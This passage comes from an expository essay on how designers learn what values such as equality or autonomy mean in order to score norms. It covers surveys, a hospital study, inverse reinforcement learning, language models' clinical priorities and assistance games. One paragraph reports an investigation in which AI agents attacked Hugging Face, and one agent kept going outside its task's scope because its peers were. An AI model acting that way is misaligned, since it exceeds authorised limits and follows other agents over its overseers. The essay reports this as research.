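Surveys reach far more people, but their questions may not be about the value being defined. In the European Values Study example, which scored a norm permitting homosexual couples to adopt, the researchers took both the weights and the meanings of the two values, religion and permissiveness, from existing answers. They split each country's respondents by whether religion was important in their lives and used each group's share as the weight of the corresponding value. (The Swedish calculation uses weights of 0.44 and 0.61. At least one must be wrong, because the two shares cannot add up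 to more than 1.) The religious group's average opinion of adoption became its rating under religion, and the other group's average became its rating under permissiveness.

This method counts everything that religious people think about adoption by homosexual couples as part of the meaning of religion. Religious Swedes gave such adoption an average rating of 0.31, so under this method the value of religion in Sweden favours it. But these respondents may support it for reasons unconnected with their faith, such as a belief in equal treatment.

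In Albania, people who did not consider religion important still disapproved, on average, of both adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. The method therefore treated permissiveness as a reason against permitting either, and recommended prohibiting both. Hardly anyone would accept that meaning of "permissiveness". The survey questions covered people's opinions on parenting and divorce, not whether permitting these things would promote permissiveness.

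### Doctors judge patient cases

In a study at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors and nurses read a patient's case and say directly whether a medical action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, describe one of the first cases the team compiled. A 73-year-old patient with complex chronic disease had less than six months to live and was assigned a level of care limited to controlling symptoms. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen for comfort. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice. A single label such as "good care" would have hidden this conflict.

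The researchers first tried to write the definitions by talking to three doctors over several months. This was slow, and any resulting formula would have represented only those three. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, therefore set out a plan based on questionnaires:

1. Five professionals go through 75 real cases, 15 each, and pick out those in which the principles might conflict.
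2. The researchers vary the details of these cases to create about 150 realistic synthetic ones.
3. Ten professionals predict how the proposed action will change the patient's condition, each for 15 cases.
4. The same ten judge the four principles in 45 other cases each, so that three people judge every case. They see the predicted changes but not the diagnosis.
5. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the formula that best fits the judgements on each principle.

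The candidate formulas combine the patient's recorded variables using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search maximises

$$\mathrm{Aff}(f)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Comp}(f)$$

where $\mathrm{Aff}$ measures how well the formula $f$ fits the judgements, $\mathrm{Comp}$ counts its operations, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra operation has to improve the fit by more than 0.01. The penalty matters because the formulas for beneficence and non-maleficence can draw on 13 variables, each measured before and after the action, and a complicated enough formula could fit 150 cases by accident.

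The design sensibly has professionals judge concrete cases, which is easier than defining beneficence, and having three judgements per case will show how far they disagree. But the variables for autonomy have a serious gap. The team's discussions with the doctors produced three norms: inform the patient, respect the patient's wishes, and do not coerce the patient. The three variables record whether the patient understands the instructions, whether somebody has explained the possible treatments, and whether the patient decided without pressure. None records whether the staff then did what the patient wanted, so any formula based on these variables would give the same grade for autonomy to a doctor who respects an informed refusal and one who ignores it.

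The team found no variables for justice, because judging it requires a comparison with how similar patients fare. Participants will still rate justice, but the team cannot yet build a formula for it. The published rules for building formulas also list the professional's own answer among the inputs. This must be a mistake, because the best formula would then just repeat that answer.

The team does not appear to have published any results. The design paper's conclusion refers to a study the researchers "conducted", but the paper contains no judgements or fitted formulas, and Osman's later overview still describes the study as ongoing. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, a page from the EU-funded project behind the work, describes the planned tool. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the EU's research database, lists a report on the set-up of the hospital case.

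In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) propose using the definitions, once learned, to predict how well each action would align with each principle, and offering the doctor only Pareto-optimal actions. An action is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one principle without doing worse on another. The protocol would then make the doctor's choice obligatory for patients in the same state.

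They conclude that such a protocol is aligned with all four principles "by construction", but this does not follow. Suppose an action scores 0.9 for beneficence and -0.8 for each of the other three. It is still Pareto-optimal if every alternative scores below 0.9 for beneficence, however well the alternatives score on the other principles. They leave tests on the hospital's protocols for future work.

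### An algorithm that keeps asking

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine three of the tasks in one algorithm, which learns what the values mean, how people weigh them and which people to group together. An earlier version, in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, handled single decisions, and the researchers tested it on real data about choices between train journeys. The new version handles sequences of actions, so it also has to learn how to act.

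The algorithm learns from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. For each pair, a member of the society says which trajectory is better aligned with each value, and which is better overall given their own priorities. Overall preferences alone would not show whether someone cares little about a value or understands it differently.

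Comparisons have two advantages over other kinds of evidence. First, people do not have to put a number on every option, which some earlier methods required. Second, comparisons can help avoid a problem with definitions learned only from watching people's behaviour, which may separate the best actions from the rest without grading the rest correctly. That would be a serious flaw in an alignment score, because a designer also needs to know how bad the poor norms are.

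From the answers, the algorithm learns a reward vector, which gives every action in every state one number per value. Adding up the numbers for one value along a trajectory gives the trajectory's alignment with that value. This is the value definition, and the whole society shares it. Each group, or cluster, has its own weights, which add up to 1. The overall alignment of trajectory $\tau$ for cluster $l$ is

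$$A_l(\tau)=\sum_i w_{l,i}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}R_i(s,a)$$

where $R_i(s,a)$ is the reward for value $i$ when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $w_{l,i}$ is the cluster's weight for that value. The probability that a member of the cluster prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is then

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{e^{A_l(\tau)}}{e^{A_l(\tau)}+e^{A_l(\tau')}}$$

One of the paper's two test tasks involves firefighters in a burning building. Their values are professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. Suppose one trajectory scores 3 for professionalism and 1 for proximity, and another scores 1 and 2. For a cluster that weighs the values equally, the totals are 2 and 1.5, and the model gives a 62 per cent chance that a member prefers the first trajectory. For a cluster that gives proximity a weight of 0.8, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, and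 the chance falls to 40 per cent. The two clusters tend to prefer different trajectories even though they agree on what both values mean.

Training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm fits the reward vector, the weights and the clusters to a fixed set of comparisons.
2. A software agent acts in the environment, guided by the current estimates, and stores what happens.
3. At regular intervals, the algorithm picks some members of the society at random and asks them to compare pairs of these new trajectories.
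4. It moves each member to the cluster that best predicts that member's overall preferences, and adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers.
5. It improves the agent's policy under the revised rewards, and returns to step 2.

The new questions matter because they give people a chance to object when the agent heads for states that the learned definition overrates.

Three measures assess what the algorithm learns. Coherence is the proportion of people's comparisons on a value that the shared definition reproduces. Representativeness is the same proportion for overall preferences, using the weights of each person's cluster. Conciseness is the proportion of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The algorithm prioritizes coherent definitions, then looks for clusters that minimize (1 - representativeness)/(1 + conciseness). Dividing by (1 + conciseness) penalizes clusters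 that rank nearly everything the same way.

### The firefighters and the car

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated societies. The firefighter society has 15 members with five sets of weights. The driving society has 28 members with 14 sets of weights, and its task is to get a car to its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). The researchers wrote a true reward vector for each task and had the simulated members answer according to it. They used half of each member's initial comparisons for training and the other half for testing.

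They compared the algorithm with its predecessor, which learns only from the fixed comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that makes new queries but does not learn clusters. They also trained policies directly on the true rewards to show what was achievable. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task and method | Overall preferences matched | Coherence for each value | Hypervolume |
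|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, no new questions | 91.5% | professionalism 0.860, proximity 0.858 | 0.0 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 92.2% | professionalism 0.863, proximity 0.920 | 35.35 |
| Firefighters, new algorithm | 96.8% | professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 | 38.98 |
| Firefighters, true rewards | – | – | 40.52 |
| Driving, no new questions | 77.1% | achievement 0.775, safety 0.682, comfort 0.628 | 0.556 |
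| Driving, PbMORL | 89.0% | achievement 0.884, safety 0.750, comfort 0.649 | 1.217 |
| Driving, new algorithm | 90.8% | achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 | 1.197 |
| Driving, true rewards | – | – | 1.233 |

Hypervolume measures how good a set of policies is when there are several values with no agreed weights. With two values, each policy is a point on a chart and covers the rectangle between that point and a reference point chosen in advance. The hypervolume is the total area that the policies cover. With a reference point of (0, 0), a policy that scores 7 for professionalism and 4 for proximity covers an area of 28. A second policy that scores 5 on both adds an area of 5 that the first doesn't cover, for a total of 33. With three values, as in the driving task, the hypervolume is a volume, which the table gives in units of 100,000.

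In the firefighter experiment without new questions, the learned definitions and weights matched 91.5 per cent of the held-out preferences, almost as many as PbMORL's, but the policies had a hypervolume of zero. Because the reference point was (0, 0), this means that none of the policies scored above zero on both values.

The policies' hypervolume of zero depends on the reference point, and a lower one would have given them some area. Maximum utility loss, also reported in the paper, is a better measure of how bad they were. It is the largest shortfall from the best true policy under any weighting of the values, so it is close to regret. It averaged 45.1 without new questions and 0.117 for the new algorithm. The best policies score no more than about 7.5 on either value, so with a loss of 45, the learned policies scored far below zero under some weighting.

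This is an example of low average error with high regret. The held-out comparisons came from the same mix of trajectories as the training data, in which four fifths followed sensible policies and the rest were random. About a third of pairs drawn at random from that mix compare a sensible trajectory with a random one, and even a crude definition may get many of those right. But the trained policies may produce trajectories unlike those in the mix. The researchers attribute the failure to rewards that did not carry over to the way the environment works.

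In the driving task, the new algorithm's definition of comfort contradicted about a quarter of the members' comparisons on that value. Its policies still reached 97 per cent of the hypervolume possible with the true rewards, and PbMORL reached 99 per cent with an even worse definition of comfort. So a poor definition can sometimes lead to good policies, but an alignment score for comfort computed from this definition could still rank two traffic rules wrongly.

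The clusters are also only approximate. The new algorithm found four or five clusters in the firefighter society, which has five sets of weights, but only four to six in the driving society, which has 14. Sometimes two clusters with different preferences led to the same policy. On average, fewer than half of the clusters' policies in the firefighter task were among the best available, though most of the others came close.

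### What the designer still supplies

The algorithm removes the need to write a formula for each value, but it still requires a list of value labels. A simulated firefighter can judge which of two trajectories shows more professionalism but cannot add fairness to colleagues to the list. The designer also decides what information about states and actions the definitions can use. The algorithm has no equivalent of the blank cards that let participants in the COPD workshop add shortness of breath.

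The designer also assumes that people combine values by a weighted sum. This lets success on one value make up for failure on another, which the clinicians in the COPD workshop rejected for the contributors they discussed. A weighted sum also rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. For any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the lopsided policies totals 5 or more, while the balanced one always totals 4. A person who preferred the balanced policy would not fit any cluster. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest non-linear and context-dependent value systems as future work.

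Another assumption is that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of such agreement and cite the Hospital del Mar study design, but that study has not reported whether its participants agree. The survey example suggests that the assumption can fail, at least between countries. Religious Swedes rated adoption by homosexual couples positively, while religious Czechs rated it negatively, and the method represented this difference as two meanings of religion.

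If people do not share one meaning of a value, the average coherence may not reveal it. Suppose that 60 per cent of taxpayers understand equality as a low income ratio and 40 per cent as a small gap, and that the two definitions disagree on 30 per cent of pairs. A shared definition that follows the ratio matches all of the majority's comparisons and 70 per cent of the minority's, so its coherence is 0.88. The learned definition of safety in the driving task has almost the same coherence, 0.883, but there every member shares one meaning, so the shortfall comes from imperfect learning. With real people, a designer should check the coherence for each person separately, because a group that the definition consistently fails to match probably means something else by the word.

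The simulated members also answer as many questions as the algorithm asks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will have to ask fewer questions, though their algorithm already requires less input than PbMORL, which needs preferences under weights that perhaps nobody in the society holds. The simulations do not show how the method would perform with members who get tired, contradict themselves or answer strategically.

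Finally, the researchers could calculate the hypervolume and the utility loss only because they had supplied the true rewards. A hospital that learned definitions from its doctors would have no true rewards. It could calculate how many held-out judgements the definitions match, but by that measure the firefighter policies with zero hypervolume looked nearly as good as PbMORL's. To catch such a failure, the doctors would also have to judge what the system does when it follows the learned definitions.

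## What evidence about people leaves undetermined

More data from the doctors can make up for the missing true rewards only if people with different values behave differently, and often they don't.

This problem is best known from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function, like those the firefighter algorithm learned, that explains an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell first stated the task formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

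### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because if no action is better than any other, whatever a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but there is no particular reason to think that people's actual values favour their behaviour by a wide margin.

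Other reward functions look sensible but are still wrong. Suppose a commuter travels from home to a station and then to work, and we add 0.5 to the reward for reaching the station and subtract 0.5 for leaving it. Every complete journey has the same total as before, so the commuter makes the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that, without further assumptions, behaviour can determine rewards only up to changes of this kind, however much data there is. The extra 0.5 doesn't affect predictions of commutes, but it matters for an alignment score because a simulation that stops with people at the station would score that state 0.5 too high.

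*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work that infers preferences from choices. Google researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists used the choices of Danish car buyers, who pay one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, to infer what those buyers want. They calculated that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would raise more revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, it could check the revenue forecast against its accounts. The claim that citizens would be better off is harder to test, because it also assumes that buyers choose what is good for them.

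### Two drivers on the same roads

Even when the value definitions are right, behaviour may not reveal how much weight a person gives each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simulates drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. Each driver has weights for sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (which is lower on faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time), and takes the best route under those weights. The paper's algorithm learned the three value definitions almost perfectly from comparisons of trips, then estimated each driver's weights from the routes they took.

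One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The algorithm's estimates were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties, but they wrongly imply that the driver cares about fuel. Cars use less fuel on the faster roads, so drivers who want to save time and drivers who want to save fuel take much the same routes.

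In an even clearer case from the results, a driver who weighs all three values equally has average scores of -6.796 for sustainability, -8.993 for comfort and -4.819 for efficiency, while the driver who ignores sustainability averages -6.798, -8.991 and -4.819. Anyone who watched their trips would struggle to tell which driver valued sustainability.

The mistake starts to matter when conditions change. Suppose a new traffic rule leaves the first driver with two equally comfortable routes. One uses 5 units of fuel and takes 1 of time, and the other uses 1 of fuel and takes 2 of time. The driver prefers the route with the lower weighted total of fuel and time. With the true weights, the totals are 0.67 and 1.34, so the driver takes the first route. With the estimated weights, they are 1.19 and 1.04, so the designer expects the driver to take the second. Designers of norms are especially prone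 to this error, because a new norm changes the conditions under which they collected their evidence.

### Values and ways of choosing

The simulated drivers always choose the best route for their values, but real people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They split behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the person's way of turning rewards into actions. The observer sees only the result, $p(R)$.

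Suppose a taxpayer can either declare all her income or hide some, and she always declares it. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Value of declaring | Value of hiding | Better option for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks what she values more | 1 | -1 | Declaring |
| She picks what she values less | -1 | 1 | Hiding |
| She declares out of habit, whatever she values | 0 | 0 | Neither |

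The second explanation reverses both parts of the first. A perfectly rational person with values $R$ and a perfectly anti-rational person with values $-R$ do the same thing in every situation, so no observation can tell them apart. The third explanation works for any values, because a planner that ignores values produces the same behavior under any reward function.

If an adviser acts on the first explanation when the second is true, the regret is 2, the largest possible on this scale. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case regret to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee less than half the largest possible regret.

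When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to the program for the rational taxpayer gives the program for the anti-rational one, so the two are almost equally simple. The program for the habitual taxpayer only has to store her behaviour and repeat it. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter.

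A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's particular errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer also has to decide which behaviour counts as an error, and these judgements differ between cultures and change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation was the shortest.

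*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares preferences with theories of gravity. If two theories make identical predictions, an engineer can use either, but an adviser who wants to help the taxpayer has to know which explanation is true.

Hardly anyone believes that people consistently choose what they value least, and a designer can rule this out with a single assumption, so the argument matters more in less extreme cases. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Similarly, a family that doesn't claim a benefit may not want it, or may never have heard of it. The benefit office's records look the same either way, but the scheme is failing the family only in the second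 case.

### Remedies and what they assume

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest that designers find a minimal set to build in.

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that their choices follow the same exponential formula as the firefighters' comparisons. The better option is then always the more likely choice, which rules out the anti-rational taxpayer. But people's errors are often systematic, and treating them as noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people value. Suppose people value a benefit one year away at 60 per cent of its worth today, but the model uses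 a figure of 90 per cent. Someone is indifferent between a payment worth 10 today and help with the rent next year. The help will be worth 10/0.6, or about 16.7, to this person when it arrives, but the model's estimate is 10/0.9, or about 11.1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard models, a slightly wrong discount rate, a slightly wrong model of the environment or a small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. These are worst-case results, and an experimental study cited in the paper found that a better model of human behaviour reduced the error. So psychology can help, but no model of behaviour will be free of mistakes, and the inferred rewards do not show how large the remaining error is.

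*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with one kind of error, inattention. People who demonstrate a task to a robot may neglect some aspects of it. The method directs their attention to those aspects, collects more demonstrations, and gives the earlier and later demonstrations different levels of reliability. This is sensible, but the researchers had to choose those levels, and they used simulated feedback to do so.

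Observing people in varied environments solves a different part of the problem. A road on which driving faster uses more fuel would distinguish the driver who cares about time from the one who cares about fuel. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant if people choose with a known kind of noise. Recent methods don't rely on natural variety. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates different environments for the agent it studies, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects the environments and types of feedback that reveal most about the reward. Tax offices can similarly try different rates in different regions. But variety can't distinguish the rational taxpayer from the anti-rational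 one, because they behave identically in every environment.

Designers can also ask people directly about each value, which shows how those people rank the options they never choose. The route-choice study proves that if a definition is a weighted sum of $p$ features, exact comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trips are enough to determine it. With fuel, comfort and time as the features, four trips are enough.

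However, these comparisons require people to say precisely how much better one trip is than the other, which they usually can't do. Answering a question is also a form of behaviour, so it depends both on the person's values and on how the person answers. People may misread the question, give the respectable answer or answer strategically. Asking questions is still an improvement, because it is more plausible that people usually answer honestly than that they always act optimally, but it requires an assumption about how people answer that the answers themselves can't confirm.

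No one can ask people about every outcome. De Font-Reaulx points out that he has never had the chance to show that he would dislike having scorpions in his bedroom. He argues that a machine could still infer such values from a person's other known values, because many values serve more basic ones. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will probably value being vaccinated. This could extend a definition to new situations, but the machine would need information about the person's beliefs as well as their values.

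*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes which reward functions remain possible under each kind of evidence, whereas researchers often add assumptions until only one fits. A designer can then check whether the differences between the remaining functions matter for the intended use.

An unknown constant does not change which tax ranks highest, but it can move an alignment score past a threshold such as 0.9. An unknown scale does not change the ranking when equality is the only value, but it can when there are several. Suppose a tax raises equality by 0.2 and lowers prosperity by 0.3. With equal weights, the total falls by 0.1. If equality's true scale is twice as large, the total rises by 0.1 and the designer should adopt the tax.

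### Do language models already know what people value?

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an important part of this problem had become much easier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that matches human judgements of outcomes. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Developers could therefore use a language model's judgements as the function instead of writing one by hand.

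Language models offer a serious answer to Armstrong and Mindermann because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain each other's actions, excuse mistakes and argue about what is good for someone. From this text, they can pick up the shared assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. For example, a language model would immediately suggest that the family may not know about the benefit.

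Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the institute replied with Soares's point that a capable machine may understand human values without acting on them. Recent events support the distinction. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but that its peers were taking part and it should continue.

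This reply matters less for alignment scores, because a designer who uses a language model to grade simulated societies needs good judgements from it but does not have to give it control of anything. A more relevant objection is that judgements that are reliable in ordinary cases may fail under a powerful search for high scores, as the average-speed measure did in the traffic simulation. Barnett's argument also assumes that there is a common human judgement for the model to learn. Where people disagree, a single definite answer favours some people's judgements over others'.

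### Language models and physicians

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and compared the choices of 25 physicians in the United States with those of 12 general-purpose language models. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

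The researchers labelled how each option affects the four principles and estimated the weights that best explained each participant's choices. The log-odds of choosing an option are the weighted sum of its advantages over the other option on each principle. Suppose the alternative to holding the patient has the opposite effects, so that each principle gives one option a 2-point advantage. If autonomy has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.25, the log-odds of holding the patient are -1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.5, a probability of about 38 per cent. The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

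Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the physicians as a group. OpenAI partly funded the study, and newer models may have different priorities.

The models usually discussed the values on both sides before making a recommendation. But when asked each question ten times, eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. So a model can describe a disagreement accurately and still recommend the same option to nearly every patient.

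The shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59 per cent of the labels. With the new labels, the top priority stayed the same for six of the twelve models, and the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians was more stable, so the finding that some models are unusual is better supported than any particular share. The method also attributes choices to values, although the choices may come from beliefs. A physician who opposes holding the patient may care a great deal about autonomy, or may doubt that it would prevent harm.

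### Whose values should count

Even if all of these measurements were perfect, a hospital would know exactly how physicians weigh autonomy, but not whether an advice system should use the physicians' weights. Patients might reasonably want their own weights to count, since the decisions concern their bodies. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result with the philosopher David Hume's point that what is the case does not imply what ought to be without some further premise.

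Even when a system serves only one person, somebody has to decide what it should act on. Großmann cites a 2020 paper in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. This person instructs the system to buy cigarettes, but it is in their interest not to smoke. Evidence can establish both the instruction and the interest, but not which one the system should act on.

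With several people, the designer also has to choose how to combine their views. Suppose 25 doctors give autonomy an average weight of 0.4 and 100 patients give it 0.6. The combined weight is 0.56 if every person counts equally and 0.50 if the two groups count equally. Großmann cites Baum and Slavkovik (2025) for the point that combining people's preferences may only move the normative choice elsewhere. He also cites a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, and replies that somebody then has to define a fair process.

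That reply is correct, but it isn't a strong objection to the proposal. People who disagree about autonomy may still agree on who should have a vote, and democracies depend on such agreement. A fair process also gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, and a learning algorithm does not.

If a tax office learns the meaning of equality from taxpayers instead of choosing between the income gap and the income ratio itself, it still has to choose whom to ask, which answers to treat as mistakes and how to combine the rest. These choices can change the best tax rate as much as the choice of formula can, and they are harder for taxpayers to notice.

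## Scoring norms when several value definitions are possible

Even after a tax office has decided whom to ask and which answers to treat as mistakes, several definitions of equality will often fit what people said. The office can pick one definition, or it can score every tax under each of them and report the individual scores as well as their average, because an average can hide complete disagreement among them.

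Averaging scores across definitions requires weights that can be justified. If taxpayers agree on what they mean but the office is unsure what that is, the weights are probabilities, which the office can estimate from people's judgements of test cases. If 60 per cent of taxpayers mean the income ratio and 40 per cent mean the gap, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give everyone an equal say. These weights are shares of taxpayers rather than probabilities, so a larger survey won't move them towards 1 and 0. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on which definitions the designer lists. A designer who lists the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices next to a minimum income gives three quarters of the weight to much the same idea. If there is no basis for any weights, the office can still report the range of scores.

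### Three taxes under two definitions

In the single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the incremental tax ranked first under the definition that rewards more equal totals, while having no tax ranked first under the one that rewards only A's gain. Self-interest is a poor definition of equality, but the sharp disagreement makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Regret in the table is how far a norm falls short of the best of the three under the same definition.

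| Norm | Score for equal totals | Score for A's gain | Average, equal weights | Regret for equal totals | Regret for A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | -0.237 | 0.188 | -0.025 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Incremental tax | -0.143 | 0.115 | -0.014 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Flat tax | -0.188 | 0.143 | -0.022 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Each of the three norms does clear harm under one definition and clear good under the other, so averaging across the definitions makes them all look nearly neutral.

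Now let $p$ be the weight on equal totals, with the rest on A's gain. The expected scores are

- $0.188-0.424p$ for no tax
- $0.115-0.258p$ for the incremental tax
- $0.143-0.330p$ for the flat tax

Having no tax is best when $p$ is below 0.434, and the incremental tax is best above that. The flat tax is never best, because it beats the incremental tax only when $p$ is below 0.381 and beats having no tax only when $p$ is above 0.475. So the designer only needs enough evidence to tell whether $p$ is above or below 0.434.

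A designer who does not trust any weights can instead choose the norm with the smallest maximum regret. This rule, called minimax regret, selects the flat tax, which falls short by about 0.045 whichever definition is right. The incremental tax could fall short by up to 0.072, and no tax by up to 0.094.

The rules differ because a large gain under one definition can offset a loss under the other in an expected score, while minimax regret depends only on the worst shortfall and so favours compromises. The flat tax is not a very good compromise, because a lottery that picks no tax 43 per cent of the time and the incremental tax otherwise has a higher expected score under both definitions. Few governments would set taxes by lottery, though, and an official who has to face the losing side may reasonably prefer a small, certain regret to a gamble between two larger ones.

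Both rules assume that 0.1 on one scale matters as much as 0.1 on the other, but the formulas don't ensure this. If a point of equality matters twice as much, the threshold for $p$ falls from 0.434 to 0.277, and minimax regret selects the incremental tax instead of the flat one. Rescaling each scale so that the best norm gets 1 and the worst gets 0 removes the difference in units, but the result then depends on which norms are on the list.

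Choosing the norm with the best worst-case score is even more fragile. In the table, this rule selects the incremental tax, whose worst score is -0.143. Every score for equal totals is negative and every score for A's gain is positive, so the equal-totals definition alone determines the choice. If the designer instead measures each score as a change from no tax, the worst cases are -0.072 for the incremental tax, -0.045 for the flat tax and 0 for no tax, so the same rule selects no tax.

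Before arguing about rules, a designer should look for a norm that does well under every candidate. Suppose the players pool each round's winnings and split them equally. The round then ends at (16, 16) or (14.5, 14.5), which scores 0 for equal totals and 0.343 for A's gain. This beats all three taxes under both definitions, whatever $p$ is. (B would object, since defecting would no longer pay.)

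### Finding out first, and assistance games

The office may also be able to ask A which definition is right before it chooses a tax. With equal weights, the best tax without asking has an expected score of -0.014. If A answers first, the office would score -0.143 half the time and 0.188 the other half, an average of 0.022. Asking therefore raises the expected score by about 0.036. If $p$ is already 0.95, the gain is only 0.004, which may not justify the cost of a survey.

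AI safety researchers have built models in which a machine does this reasoning itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on an objective that only the person knows. This game is the original version of the assistance games that express Russell's three principles mathematically.

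In the paper's example, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 defines the objective, and the robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. A batch of $a$ paperclips and $b$ staples is worth $\theta a+(1-\theta)b$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

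She should therefore give up 0.02 to teach the robot. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. A learner that assumes people do what is best for them at the time will misread someone who acts this way, so a tax office that infers values from choices should consider whether taxpayers know it is doing so.

Assistance games are hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version with repeated play and gives efficient algorithms that guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best achievable value. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) exactly solves a class of problems in which one step can resolve the robot's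 uncertainty.

### The off-switch game

Russell's point that an uncertain machine has reason to leave its off-switch working rests on a second game of this kind. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

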